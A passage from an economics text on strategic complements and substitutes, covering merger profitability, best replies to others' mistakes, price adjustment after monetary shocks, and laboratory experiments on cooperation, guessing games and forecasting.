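p·h/6 − (1 − p/2)·h²

For any p above zero, this is positive when h is small enough. The best bias shrinks as observation becomes less likely, but it reaches zero only when rivals see nothing. At p = 1, the best output is the leader's 0.50. At p = 0.5 it is 0.389, which raises expected profit from 0.111 to 0.113. At p = 0.1 it is 0.342, and the gain is less than 0.0001. In practice, a gain that small might never outweigh the noise in a firm's yearly results.

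Heifetz and colleagues study a different kind of imperfect observation, in which each player sees the other's bias plus a random error. In their example with overconfident players, the population still moves to the same level of overconfidence as under perfect observation, provided that the initial biases lie within a large enough bounded range. The error is also bounded, so a player who sees a signal far from zero can be sure that the opponent is biased. Heifetz and colleagues could not extend their general theorem to noisy signals, because games with private information often have many equilibria close together, and whether a bias raises a player's payoff can depend on which equilibrium is played.

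#### How a bias might become visible

Heller and Winter suggest that people reveal their biases through the newspapers they read, the ideologies they follow and their personalities. A player with coarse preferences might reveal them in conversation, for example by calling one offer fair and another unacceptable. But others have reason to imitate such signals. A negotiator who would accept a low offer also gains by calling it unacceptable, so words alone may not show who would reject it. Heifetz and colleagues find that overconfidence also survives in a version of their example where players can exaggerate their bias but lose more payoff the more they exaggerate.

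Rivals may not need to see the bias itself if it lasts long enough. In Berman and Heller's example, the rival only has to observe how its competitor's price affects its own sales and adjust its own price. It does not have to know that the competitor's analyst ignored the weather. The naive analyst must stay in the job long enough for the rival to respond, because until then the high price only lowers the profit of the analyst's firm. If that firm, firm 1, charges $21.88 while its rival still charges $16.67, it earns 250.7, which is 27 less than it would earn without the bias.

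## When does a group gain by deviating together?

A single player that moves slightly away from a Nash equilibrium gains only if the others respond in its favour. A group can also gain because its members' actions affect each other's payoffs. Before two firms merge, for example, each ignores the effect of its action on the other's profit. The merged firm maximises their combined profit, so a small joint move in the direction that helps both partners pays if the remaining firms don't change their actions. When the remaining firms do best-reply, their response may add to the merged firm's gain or turn it into a loss.

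### Two of three firms merge

In the quantity game with three firms, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/16, so any two of them earn 1/8 together. If two merge, the market has two sellers, and each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. The merging firms' combined profit falls from 1/8 to 1/9, while the outsider's rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds drew attention to such losses in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983). In a 1980 working-paper version, *Losses from Merger*, they split the change in profit into two parts. If the outsider kept producing 1/4, the merged firm would cut the pair's output from 1/2 to 3/8 and earn 0.141, a gain of 0.016. But the outsider expands until both firms produce 1/3, which lowers the merged firm's profit by 0.030, to 0.111. The first part is never negative, because the merged firm could leave its output unchanged. A merger without extra costs can therefore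 lose money only through the outsiders' response.

The merged firm would avoid the loss if it could commit to the old output of 1/2, since the outsider would then stay at 1/4. But the merged firm's best reply to 1/4 is 3/8, so the outsider expects it to cut output. The merger works like a manager's contract that penalises sales, which lowers the firm's profit under strategic substitutes.

### Why about 80 per cent of firms must join

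Suppose k of n firms merge and leave o outsiders, so that o = n − k. If the group produces Q in total, the outsiders best-reply to the group and to one another, and each produces (1 − Q)/(o + 1). The price is also (1 − Q)/(o + 1), so the group earns

Q(1 − Q)/(o + 1)

This profit is highest at Q = 1/2 and falls equally on either side. Before the merger, the group produces k/(n + 1). The merged firm is one of o + 1 sellers and produces 1/(o + 2), which is less. If the group started at or below 1/2, the cut takes it further from the best output. If it started above 1/2, the cut may go too far. The merger pays only if the new output is closer to 1/2 than the old one, which requires the two outputs to add up to more than 1:

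k/(n + 1) + 1/(o + 2) > 1, or (o + 1)(o + 2) < n + 1

A merger that leaves one outsider therefore pays only if the industry has more than five firms, and one that leaves two outsiders only if it has more than eleven. At the break-even point, n equals o² + 3o + 1, and the outsiders' share of all firms is

o/n = 1/(o + 3 + 1/o)

A merger can break even with at most one-fifth of the firms outside it, and it reaches this limit when there is one outsider. A merger of fewer than 80 per cent of the firms therefore always reduces the merging firms' combined profit. When four firms out of five merge, their combined profit is 1/9 both before and after.

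In larger industries, a larger share of the firms must merge for the merger to be profitable, such as 10 firms out of 12 or 92 out of 100. Salant and colleagues point out that even 98 per cent may not be enough. If 2,940 of 3,000 firms merged, their combined profit would fall by a fifth. Adding firms to an unprofitable merger can increase the loss. In an industry of 12, a merger of two firms loses 0.005 and a merger of seven loses 0.021.

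### The same merger with prices

Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, found that when firms sell differentiated goods and compete in prices, mergers of any size are profitable, and larger mergers are more profitable. Suppose three firms charge prices x1, x2 and x3, and firm 1 sells 20 − x1 + 0.4(x2 + x3) units, with matching formulas for the other two. In Nash equilibrium, each charges $16.67 and earns $277.8, as in the two-firm game.

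A small increase in firm 1's price has no direct effect on its own profit, but each dollar of the increase sends 0.4 customers to firm 2, which earns $6.67 per customer. Firm 1 takes this into account only after the two merge. If firm 3 kept its price at 16.67, the merged firm would charge 22.22 for both goods and earn 296.3 on each. But firm 3's best reply slopes up, so it raises its price to 19.23. The merged firm then charges 23.08 and earns 319.5 on each good, while firm 3 earns 369.8.

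The table also includes two games of strategic substitutes. In one, the three firms sell complementary goods, so the 0.4 becomes −0.4. In the other, three neighbours give to the park, and two of them agree to maximise their combined payoff.

| Game | Pair's payoff before | If the outsider stays put | After all replies | Outsider's payoff before | Outsider's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
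| Quantity | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.0625 | 0.111 |
| Public good | 0.875 | 0.888 | 0.861 | 0.438 | 0.472 |
| Price, complementary goods | 102.0 | 105.0 | 102.8 | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Price, substitute goods | 555.6 | 592.6 | 639.1 | 277.8 | 369.8 |

When all externalities have the same sign, the pair moves in the direction that helps everyone. Under strategic complements, the outsider moves the same way and adds to the pair's gain. Under strategic substitutes, it moves the opposite way, which reduces the gain and can eliminate it if the response is strong enough. With complementary goods, where prices are strategic substitutes, the pair cuts its prices from 7.14 to 6.06, but the outsider raises its own only to 7.58, so the merger is still slightly profitable.

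In all four games, the outsider gains more than either member of the pair. It benefits from their restraint without showing any, much as a follower benefits from a leader's higher price. In the game with substitute goods, firm 3 could match the merged firm's price of 23.08 and earn 355.0. This is more than the 319.5 the merged firm earns on each good, because both goods competing with firm 3's would be priced at 23.08, while each of the merged firm's goods competes with one priced at 19.23. Firm 3's best reply earns it even more. In the quantity game, the outsider earns as much as the whole merged firm, whose former owners share the profit.

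### A merged firm no larger than one old firm

In the simple quantity model, the merged firm owns twice as much as the outsider but produces the same amount. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, explain that the merger has the same effect as shutting down the acquired firm. They argue that a plausible theory of mergers must let firms combine useful assets.

*Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger* (Perry and Porter, 1985) gives each firm some capital. A firm's marginal cost rises with its output, but more slowly if it has more capital, and a merged firm keeps both partners' capital. Suppose that producing x units in one factory costs x². Each of three firms then produces 1/6, and two of them together earn 0.1111. If those two merge, they can divide production between two factories, so producing Q units costs Q²/2. The merged firm produces 0.273 and earns 0.1116, slightly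 more than the two firms earned before merging.

The merged firm now keeps 60 per cent of the market instead of half, because a second factory is worth having. The outsider's rising costs also limit its expansion, and the slope of its best reply is −1/4 instead of −1/2. The outsider's profit still rises by much more than the merged firm's, from 0.056 to 0.066.

A fixed cost at each plant also favours merging, because the merged firm can close one of its plants. But Salant and colleagues note that the saving may be smaller than the loss from the outsiders' expansion. In the three-firm game without other costs, the saving would have to exceed 0.014 for the merger to be profitable.

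The 80 per cent condition depends on linear demand as well as constant costs. If the price is 1 divided by total output and each unit costs 1, three firms earn 1/9 each and two firms earn 1/4 each. A merger of two of the three firms then raises their joint profit from 0.222 to 0.25 without any cost saving. The pair cuts its output from 0.444 to 0.25, but the outsider adds only 0.028. Hennessy, in *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable*, identified a well-behaved demand function for which every merger pays.

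Salant and colleagues also considered whether firms sophisticated enough to merge would treat their rivals' output as fixed. A merged firm that acted as leader would never lose by merging. In *The merger paradox and why aspiration levels let it fail in the laboratory*, Huck, Konrad and colleagues found that merged firms in laboratory quantity markets produced significantly more than their competitors, and that mergers were not unprofitable.

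Firms might also do better with a looser link than a merger. *Cross Ownership Versus Merger Under Product Differentiation* (2026) compares mergers with arrangements in which firms own parts of one another, and finds that equal stakes are better for the participants under quantity competition. In the three-firm game, if two firms each own a fifth of the other and weigh its profit accordingly, they earn 0.123 together, which is more than the 0.111 they would earn by merging but less than the 0.125 they would earn without any link.

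### Cost savings and buyers

A merger may also lower costs below what either partner could achieve alone. Suppose each unit in the three-firm quantity game costs 0.5 and the price is 1.5 minus total output, which leaves the original profits unchanged. If merging lowers the pair's unit cost by s, the merged firm earns ((1 + 2s)/3)². This exceeds 1/8, the pair's combined profit before merging, when s is above about 0.03, or 6 per cent of the original cost.

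The price falls only if the saving s is much larger, above 0.25, which is half the original cost. Buyers then gain and the outsider loses. If s is between 0.03 and 0.25, the merging firms and the outsider all gain while buyers pay more.

Farrell and Shapiro proved in *Horizontal Mergers* (1990) that under quantity competition, any merger without such savings, or synergies, raises the price. As Kaplow and Shapiro present Farrell and Shapiro's condition, a merger lowers the price only if the merged firm's marginal cost is below the more efficient partner's by more than the other partner's profit margin. In one of Kaplow and Shapiro's examples, the price is 100 and the partners' marginal costs are 70 and 90, so the merged firm's marginal cost would have to be below 60. Reisinger and Zenger found in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* (2025) that when marginal costs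 are constant, the price effect depends only on the number of firms and the smaller partner's market share.

When firms compete on price, the cost saving a merger needs to keep prices from rising depends on what share of the customers who leave one merging firm go to the other. Kaplow and Shapiro calculate that if a quarter do and each firm's margin is 35 per cent of its price, the merger must cut marginal cost by about 18 per cent.

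### Waiting for others to merge

If outsiders gain more from a merger than the merging firms do, each firm would rather let others merge. Suppose firm 1 in the original three-firm quantity game wants to buy both rivals. A rival that alone refuses to sell will earn 1/9, so each will ask for at least that much. A monopoly earns 1/4, so after paying at least 2/9 for the two rivals, firm 1 would keep at most 0.028, less than half of what it earns now. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, let firms decide whether to sell and found that firms can monopolise an industry through acquisition only if it has relatively few firms. *Mergers under Entry* extends their model to a dynamic game in which one merger may lead to others, and finds that welfare-reducing mergers can then occur even among many firms.

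Under price competition, the gain from a complete merger can be large enough that every firm would join. In the three-firm price game, each firm would earn 500 if all merged, while a firm that stayed out as the other two merged would earn 369.8. But with six firms and the same total cross-effect of 0.8 spread evenly over five rivals, a lone outsider would earn 536.9, so it would refuse an equal share of the complete merger's profit, which is still 500 per firm.

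Entry can remove the outsiders' advantage. *Horizontal Mergers with Free Entry* (Davidson and Mukherjee, 2004) assumes that firms enter until the last one just breaks even. Suppose entering the quantity game costs 1/16, so that three firms enter. If firms expect two of them to merge, a fourth enters, and the three sellers left after the merger each earn 1/16 before the entry cost. The outsiders break even, but the merged firm has paid the entry cost twice and loses 1/16.

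Davidson and Mukherjee find that a merger without cost savings also fails under price competition, because it attracts new competitors. The contrast between the quantity and price games therefore holds only while the number of firms is fixed. With free entry, a merger pays only if it brings a large enough cost saving. In the example with a unit cost of 0.5, if the number of firms can vary continuously, the saving must be about 0.10 instead of 0.03.

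Firms may also merge because they fear being left out. Fridolfsson and Stennek (1999), in *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices*, study mergers that harm outsiders. Suppose merging in the three-firm quantity game lowers the pair's unit cost by 0.3 but requires a one-off payment of 0.17. Each partner's profit then falls from 0.0625 to 0.057, but the outsider's falls to 0.054. If firms expect two of the three to merge, each would rather be one of the two. Before the merger, investors value each firm at an average of these two lower profits. The partners' share prices therefore rise when they announce the deal, although both will earn less than if nobody had merged.

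## How should a player respond when others make mistakes?

When some players deviate from their Nash actions, the Nash action is generally no longer a best reply for the rest. This is true whether they deviate by mistake or by commitment. A player who commits to a deviation relies on the others to respond to this change in their best replies.

Suppose firm 2 in the quantity game produces 0.40 by mistake instead of 1/3. Firm 1's best reply is to produce 0.30, which earns it 0.090, compared with 0.089 if it stays at 1/3. In the price game, if firm 2 mistakenly charges $20 instead of $16.67, firm 1 should charge $18, which earns it 324.0 instead of 322.2. With strategic substitutes, the informed firm adjusts in the opposite direction from the error, so total output is 0.033 above equilibrium, rather than the 0.067 it would be if firm 1 stayed at 1/3. With strategic complements, it adjusts in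 the same direction, so both prices end up above equilibrium.

The informed player's best response to a mistake depends on the slope of its own best reply, rather than the slope of the rival's, which determines the best commitment. In the contest with unit costs of 1 and 2, if the underdog mistakenly exerts 0.15 instead of 0.111, the favourite should raise its effort from 0.222 to 0.237. If the favourite mistakenly exerts 0.30, the underdog should cut its effort, just as it would if the favourite had committed to 0.30. As with commitments, the externality determines only whether the error helps or hurts the informed player.

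### How far an error moves the average

Suppose that in a large group each player's best reply is a + b times the average action. In the Nash equilibrium everyone plays x\*. Now a share s of the players mistakenly plays x\* + e, and the others know this and best-reply to the actual average. If the average ends up d above x\*, each informed player moves by b·d, so

d = s·e + (1 − s)·b·d, and so d = s·e / (1 − (1 − s)·b)

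If the informed players stayed at x\*, the average would move by s·e. The table gives the shift in the average as a fraction of the error e.

| Share of players in error | Informed players follow (b = 0.8) | Informed players stay put (b = 0) | Informed players offset (b = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

At b = 0.8, a mistake by one player in ten moves the average by more than a third of the error. As b approaches 1, even a tiny minority can move the average by almost the full error. At b = −0.8, the informed players undo part of the error but never all of it, because if the average were back at x\*, they would have no reason to deviate from it.

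Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so e is the part of the error that the mistaken players share. The formula also assumes that informed players know how many others are wrong and by how much. A player who knows the Nash equilibrium but believes that everyone else is playing it will also play x\*.

### Why prices may lag behind the money supply

Haltiwanger and Waldman applied this reasoning to whole economies in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989). Their models contain sophisticated agents, who correctly predict what everyone will do, and naive agents, who do not. In the 1989 paper, Haltiwanger and Waldman found that naive agents have a disproportionately large effect on the economy when actions are strategic complements.

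The theory can help explain why prices adjust slowly when the money supply changes. If the money supply falls by 10 per cent and every firm cuts its price by 10 per cent, nobody's real income changes. Suppose each firm's best price is (1 − b) times the money supply plus b times the average price. When the money supply falls from 100 to 90, so does the equilibrium price. If half the firms keep charging 100 and b is 0.8 (complements), the informed firms charge 96.7 and the average price is 98.3. If b is −0.8 (substitutes), the informed firms charge 87.1 and the average is 93.6. With complements, even firms that know the new equilibrium price charge well above it, because other firms do.

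In *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model*, Bomfim and Diebold (1996) found that small departures from rational expectations had only small effects on their own, but that strategic complementarity magnified them enough for monetary policy to influence output.

Naive firms may also have adaptive expectations, which means that they expect last period's average price to continue and best-reply to it. The gap between the average price and its equilibrium level is then multiplied each period by

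s·b / (1 − (1 − s)·b)

| Share of naive firms | Complements (b = 0.8) | Substitutes (b = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | −0.29 |
| 25% | 0.50 | −0.13 |

A negative number means that the average price has moved to the other side of equilibrium. If all firms are naive, the gap shrinks at the same rate under complements and substitutes, although under substitutes the price swings above and below equilibrium. The speeds differ when the two types of firm are mixed. When half the firms are naive, 13 per cent of the original gap remains after five periods under complements and 0.2 per cent under substitutes.

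### An experiment with a monetary shock

Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Students at the University of Zurich played in fixed groups of four for 30 periods. In each period, every student chose a price from 1 to 30 and stated what average price they expected from the other three. After period 15, the experimenters halved the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. All the students received new payoff tables before choosing again and knew that the others had them too.

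Ten groups played a game of complements and nine played a game of substitutes. Best replies had a slope of +1 in the first game and −1 in the second, except near the equilibrium, where they were flat in both. Fehr and Tyran kept the equilibrium prices, the payoffs from best-replying and the loss from any given mistake the same in both games. They also made the Nash equilibrium the only efficient outcome, because students in pilot sessions with a more ordinary market had tried to collude after the shock, which slowed price adjustment.

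| After the shock | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price relative to equilibrium, first period | +6.60 | −1.17 |
| Average expected price relative to equilibrium, first period | +8.03 | +0.92 |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price, first period | 23% | 67% |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price, third period | 28% | 92% |
| Periods in which the average price differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

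Students in both games were good at choosing best replies. More than 80 per cent of their choices after the shock were exact best replies to the prices they expected. Their expectations differed between the games. Under complements, about half expected prices within two units of the old level, while almost none did under substitutes.

Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory explains part of this difference. In simulations with three adaptive players and one rational player, prices reached equilibrium in period 18 under substitutes and period 26 under complements. But no single mix of types fitted both games. The substitutes data resembled groups with one adaptive player in four, while the complements data resembled groups in which everyone was adaptive after the first period. The slope of the best reply therefore seems to have affected how many students were adaptive, as well as how much influence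 the adaptive ones had.

Fehr and Tyran suggest that students were less naive under substitutes because naive expectations were further from the truth. In their game, if everyone had replied to the old prices, each student would have misjudged the others' average by about 2 units under complements and by 22 to 24 under substitutes. The same pattern appears in the earlier example with slopes of 0.8 and −0.8. A naive firm that expects an average price of 100 charges 98 under complements and 82 under substitutes. If half the firms do this, the best price is 95.3 under complements and 92.3 under substitutes, so the naive firm's price is off by 2.7 and 10.3 respectively. If losses grow with the square of the distance from the best reply, its loss is about 15 times as large under substitutes.

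#### Where the errors came from

The payoff tables in the main experiment were in nominal terms, so students had to divide by the average price to find their real payoff. Some may have disliked low prices because the tables showed smaller numbers for them, a mistake called money illusion. When other groups received tables in real terms, prices under complements differed significantly from equilibrium for four periods instead of eight. Fehr and Tyran attribute the remaining delay to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a familiar starting point. Under substitutes, prices never differed significantly from equilibrium with either kind of table.

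Practice helps, but it may not remove the errors. Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2017), in *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, added repeated shocks and a regular inflow of inexperienced players to a guessing game, and found that these could slow convergence to equilibrium considerably and possibly prevent it. In a follow-up using Fehr and Tyran's pricing game with complements (Cooper, Schneider and Waldman, 2020), prices did not adjust immediately even when players had already experienced the same shock. New players slowed the adjustment further, although prices converged faster after later shocks than in the guessing game.

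### Guessing a number and forecasting a price

The slope also mattered in guessing games that people played only once, with no past prices to rely on. In Sutan and Willinger (2009), *Guessing with negative feedback*, each member of a group of eight chose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a target won a prize. In the game of complements, the target was two-thirds of the sum of 30 and the others' average. In the game of substitutes, it was 100 minus two-thirds of the others' average. The equilibrium is 60 in both games, but guesses were closer to 60 under substitutes.

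This happened even though the estimated depth of reasoning was the same in both games. Sutan and Willinger's earlier paper on the same kind of game, *Why do we guess better in negative feedback situations?* (2005), suggests that players find the equilibrium more easily when they rule out numbers alternately from below and from above. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because each step removes a third of the remaining range in both of these games.

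A different explanation is that errors at different depths of reasoning cancel out under substitutes. Suppose some people guess at random, so that their average is 50. Someone who expects only such guesses should choose about 53.3 under complements and 66.7 under substitutes, which are equally far from 60. Someone who expects half the group to guess at random and half to reason one step ahead should choose 54.4 under complements, because both halves guess too low. Under substitutes, one half guesses too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel and the best choice is 61.1.

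Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, proved that in large groups this effect makes guesses closer to equilibrium under substitutes than under complements, if players expect a mix of less sophisticated opponents. The difference disappears if each player expects everyone else to reason exactly one step less, because guesses are then equally far from the equilibrium of 60 in both games.

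Hanaki and colleagues also tested 1,432 students in groups of different sizes. In groups of eight, guesses averaged 9.2 away from 60 under substitutes and 23.4 away under complements. Numbers drawn evenly at random would be about 26 away, so the students facing complements did little better than chance. The difference between the two games was significant in groups of five or more, but not in groups of two, three or four. With two players, the games are identical, because whoever is closer to 60 wins in both. With three or four players, the theory predicts a difference if players make some random errors in choosing their best replies, so the lack of a significant difference remains unexplained.

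Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) had people forecast prices repeatedly in markets where the forecasts themselves determined the price. An early account of the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes 13 markets of six people each, who earned more if their forecasts were more accurate. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, gives the two pricing rules, to which the experimenters added random noise:

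- Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast)
- Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

The positive-feedback and negative-feedback markets both have an equilibrium price of 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5 under positive feedback, so the forecast looks almost correct. Under negative feedback the price is 50.5, and everyone can see that their forecast was wrong. In the experiment, prices converged quickly to equilibrium under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they often fluctuated widely and stayed away from it.

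Adaptive expectations alone would not produce such wide fluctuations. If everyone forecast the last price, the price under positive feedback would move about 5 per cent of the way to equilibrium each period, apart from the noise. The forecasters probably also extended recent trends, and their similar forecasts then helped those trends continue.

### When mistakes make behaviour under substitutes more volatile

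Spiegler and Waizmann (2026), in *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, found that mistakes can make behaviour more volatile than in the Nash equilibrium, even with strategic substitutes.

In their model, each player uses a machine-learning algorithm to predict the other's action from noisy data. In the main examples, the algorithm chooses between a fine model, which makes a separate prediction for each state of the world (such as each level of demand), and a coarse model, which makes one average prediction for all states. The fine model can detect real differences in the other player's behaviour across states, but it also picks up more noise. The algorithm chooses whichever model is expected to predict new data better, and the player best-replies to its prediction. It chooses the fine model if the noise in the sample varies less across states than the other player's average action does.

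Suppose the price in the quantity game is θ − x1 − x2, and both firms observe the demand level θ before choosing their quantities, x1 and x2. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces θ/3, so it adds 1/3 of a unit when θ rises by one. A firm with the coarse model does not expect its rival to expand when demand rises, so it adds 1/2. If each algorithm chooses the coarse model half the time, a firm with the fine model expects its rival to add 0.4 on average, so it adds only 0.3.

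The same mistake has the opposite effect under complements. In Spiegler and Waizmann's team-effort game, θ measures how productive effort is, and each member's effort is worth more when the other works harder. The table uses a version where the best reply has a slope of 0.8.

| Change in action when θ rises by one | Quantity game (slope −0.5) | Team effort (slope +0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 1.00 |
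| Player with the coarse model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Player with the fine model | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Average, if each model is chosen half the time | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The earlier formula still holds. In the quantity game, the coarse model produces an error of 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17 when θ rises by one. With half the players in error and a slope of −0.5, average output should be off by 0.4 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07, and it is. Players with the fine model partly offset the others' error, but because that error is an overreaction to demand, output still swings more than in the Nash equilibrium. In the team game, the error is an underreaction, and players with the fine model underreact too.

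The models differ in what determines the size and direction of the error. The formula for the average takes e as given, and a firm that keeps its old price after a monetary shock reacts too little whatever the slope. In Spiegler and Waizmann's model, a player mistakenly ignores how the other player reacts to the state. Under substitutes, that reaction is a reason to react less, so a player who ignores it reacts too much. Adaptive expectations have the same effect, which is why the naive firm in the monetary example cut its price to 82 when the new equilibrium price was 90. Under substitutes, a given error therefore moves actions less far from Nash equilibrium, but actions do not necessarily vary less.

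Spiegler and Waizmann add that prices in the quantity game are also more volatile. The extra volatility can only come from the random errors in the firms' predictions, because the larger swings in output make the expected price follow demand less closely. In the example, the expected price rises by 0.20 when θ rises by one, compared with 0.33 in the Nash equilibrium.

#### How often players use the coarse model

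With more noise in the data, the algorithms choose the coarse model more often, and output under substitutes becomes more volatile. But larger swings in a rival's output are easier to detect, which favours the fine model. These two effects balance at a single symmetric equilibrium, though there may also be asymmetric ones. In one of Spiegler and Waizmann's examples, with a slope of −0.85, one player uses the fine model 47 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent. The first player's average action responds almost three times as strongly to the state as the second's.

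Under complements, the use of coarse models can be self-reinforcing. If team members rarely adjust their effort to the state, their algorithms have little variation to detect and tend to choose the coarse model, which keeps effort rigid. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and two equally likely states differ by 4.2 standard deviations of the noise. In one equilibrium, the algorithms choose the fine model a third of the time, and average effort rises by only 0.14 for each unit of θ. In another, they almost always choose the fine model, and average effort rises by 0.96, close to the Nash response of 1.

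## What do people do in experiments?

In laboratory games, pairs who face strategic complements often cooperate more than pairs who face strategic substitutes. The difference can disappear or reverse, depending on how long partners stay together, what a player risks by cooperating first and whether players can revise their plans. First movers tend to gain less than theory predicts, because second movers do not always choose their best reply.

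### Two matched games

In a 1995 survey, Holt noted that subjects who set prices tended to end up above the Nash price, while subjects who set quantities tended to produce more than the Nash quantity. Price-setters were therefore more cooperative than Nash players, and quantity-setters were less cooperative. The slope of best replies may explain this difference, but price and quantity games differ in other ways. In the two running examples, full cooperation raises profits by 80 per cent in the price game and by 12.5 per cent in the quantity game, so price-setters have much more to gain from it.

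Potters and Suetens designed two games that differ as little as possible apart from the sign of the slope. Each of two players chooses a number from 0 to 28. Player 1's payoff in points is

Complements: −28 + 5.474x1 + 0.01x2 − 0.278x1² + 0.0055x2² + 0.165x1x2

Substitutes: −28 + 2.969x1 + 2.515x2 − 0.082x1² + 0.023x2² − 0.0485x1x2

With six coefficients in each formula, Potters and Suetens could match six features of the games.

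| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash choice | 14 | 14 |
| Nash payoff | 27.71 | 27.71 |
| Choice that maximises the joint payoff | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Each player's payoff from that choice | 41.94 | 41.94 |
| Payoff from best-replying to a partner who chooses 25.5 | 60.14 | 60.14 |
| Slope of best replies | +0.30 | −0.30 |

The gain from cheating on a cooperating partner is therefore 18.2 points in both games. But the cheat chooses 17.4 under complements, which is above the Nash choice, and 10.6 under substitutes, which is below it. Choosing one unit away from the best reply lowers the payoff by 0.278 points under complements and by 0.082 under substitutes.

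The students saw only numbers and payoffs, with no mention of prices or quantities. Potters and Suetens also ran each game with the scale reversed, so that higher choices harmed the partner. Reversing the scale did not significantly change cooperation, so they pooled the two versions.

### Thirty rounds with one partner

In November 2004, 110 students at Tilburg University played one of these games for 30 rounds. Each stayed with the same partner throughout and knew when the game would end. Potters and Suetens measured cooperation on a scale where a pair's average choice scores 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the joint maximum.

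| Degree of cooperation | Complements (28 pairs) | Substitutes (27 pairs) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| First round | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.164 |
| Rounds 1 to 15 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| Rounds 16 to 30 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.050 |
| Last round | 0.12 | −0.26 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the slope had no effect. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would roughly double these values. The overall result would still be significant at the 5 per cent level, but the result for the second half would not.

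Eleven pairs in each game reached full cooperation and kept it up until the last few rounds. Reaching it took them an average of 7 rounds under complements and 14 under substitutes. The remaining pairs account for most of the overall difference. They averaged 0.20 under complements and −0.08 under substitutes, and this gap widened over time.

### Why complements helped

If one player always chooses 25.5 and the other best-replies, the pair's average choice is 21.5 under complements and 18.1 under substitutes. The corresponding cooperation scores are 0.65 and 0.35. Complements would therefore look more cooperative even if the same proportion of people tried to cooperate in both games. Potters and Suetens attribute their result mainly to this mixture of cooperators and best-repliers.

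This cannot be the whole reason. The pair would earn more in total under substitutes (70.9 points against 66.0), yet Potters and Suetens reach the same conclusions when they measure cooperation by payoffs. The cooperator's reaction to the partner's reply probably matters too. A reply of 17.4 is above the Nash level, so the cooperator may try again. A reply of 10.6 looks hostile, although it is equally selfish. In Potters and Suetens's simulations, cooperators try again more often after a friendlier reply and otherwise retreat or punish. These simulations reproduce the main patterns in the data.

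The students' replies matched the theory under complements but not under substitutes. If everyone best-replied to the previous round, a one-unit increase by one player would lead the partner to add 0.30 under complements and subtract 0.30 under substitutes. In the data, the partner added about 0.31 under complements and 0.14 under substitutes. People thus tended to follow a cooperative move even when the best reply was to move the other way. Among pairs that never settled on full cooperation, the response was 0.28 under complements and 0.06 under substitutes, and the second figure was not significantly different from zero.

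Few of these students could have been making the one-sided commitment that the sign rule recommends. Under complements, the most profitable commitment against a partner who best-replies is about 15.6, which adds only 0.6 points to the Nash payoff. A player who commits to 25.5 loses almost 22 points, so students who chose 25.5 were presumably hoping that their partner would do the same. Under substitutes, the best commitment is about 8.4, which adds 2 points. If one player in each pair made these commitments, the cooperation scores would be 0.09 under complements and −0.17 under substitutes. The less cooperative pairs' scores of 0.20 and −0.08 have the same signs, but a mixture of cooperation and spite could also produce them.

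### When nobody knows which round is the last

In *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016) used the same two payoff formulas, but the game continued after each round with a probability of 90 per cent, so it lasted ten rounds on average. The participants were 160 Tilburg students in ten sessions, five for each type of game. Each student played at least 20 games, changing partners after each one.

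Average choices hardly differed, at 18.70 under complements and 19.09 under substitutes (p = 0.68). On the earlier scale, these choices score 0.41 and 0.44. Under complements, cooperation was about the same as in the 30-round experiment, but under substitutes it was twice as high as in that experiment.

The averages are similar, but the choices behind them differ in two opposite ways. Almost 30 per cent of choices under substitutes were at or very near full cooperation, against about 15 per cent under complements. All other choices averaged 16.65 under substitutes and 17.59 under complements, although that difference was not significant. In the second half of the experiment, more than 20 per cent of students opened with full cooperation under substitutes, against about 5 per cent under complements. A test that counts each session as one observation gives p = 0.016 for the difference in opening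 choices over all 20 games, but 0.075 for the last ten. With only five sessions of each type, such tests can miss real differences.

*Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), the article based on this experiment, reports that choices were significantly more cooperative under substitutes in the first rounds, but not over the games as a whole. Players were more likely to follow a partner's cooperative moves under complements, which offset the less cooperative start. In the 2016 version, which excludes choices at full cooperation from this estimate, a partner's choice that was one unit higher raised a player's next choice by 0.78 under complements and 0.58 under substitutes.

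### The risk of cooperating first

A common way to sustain cooperation in a repeated game is to threaten to play Nash forever after the first betrayal. A player who cheats then gets 60.14 once and 27.71 in every later round, instead of 41.94 in every round. If the game continues with probability δ, cheating does not pay when

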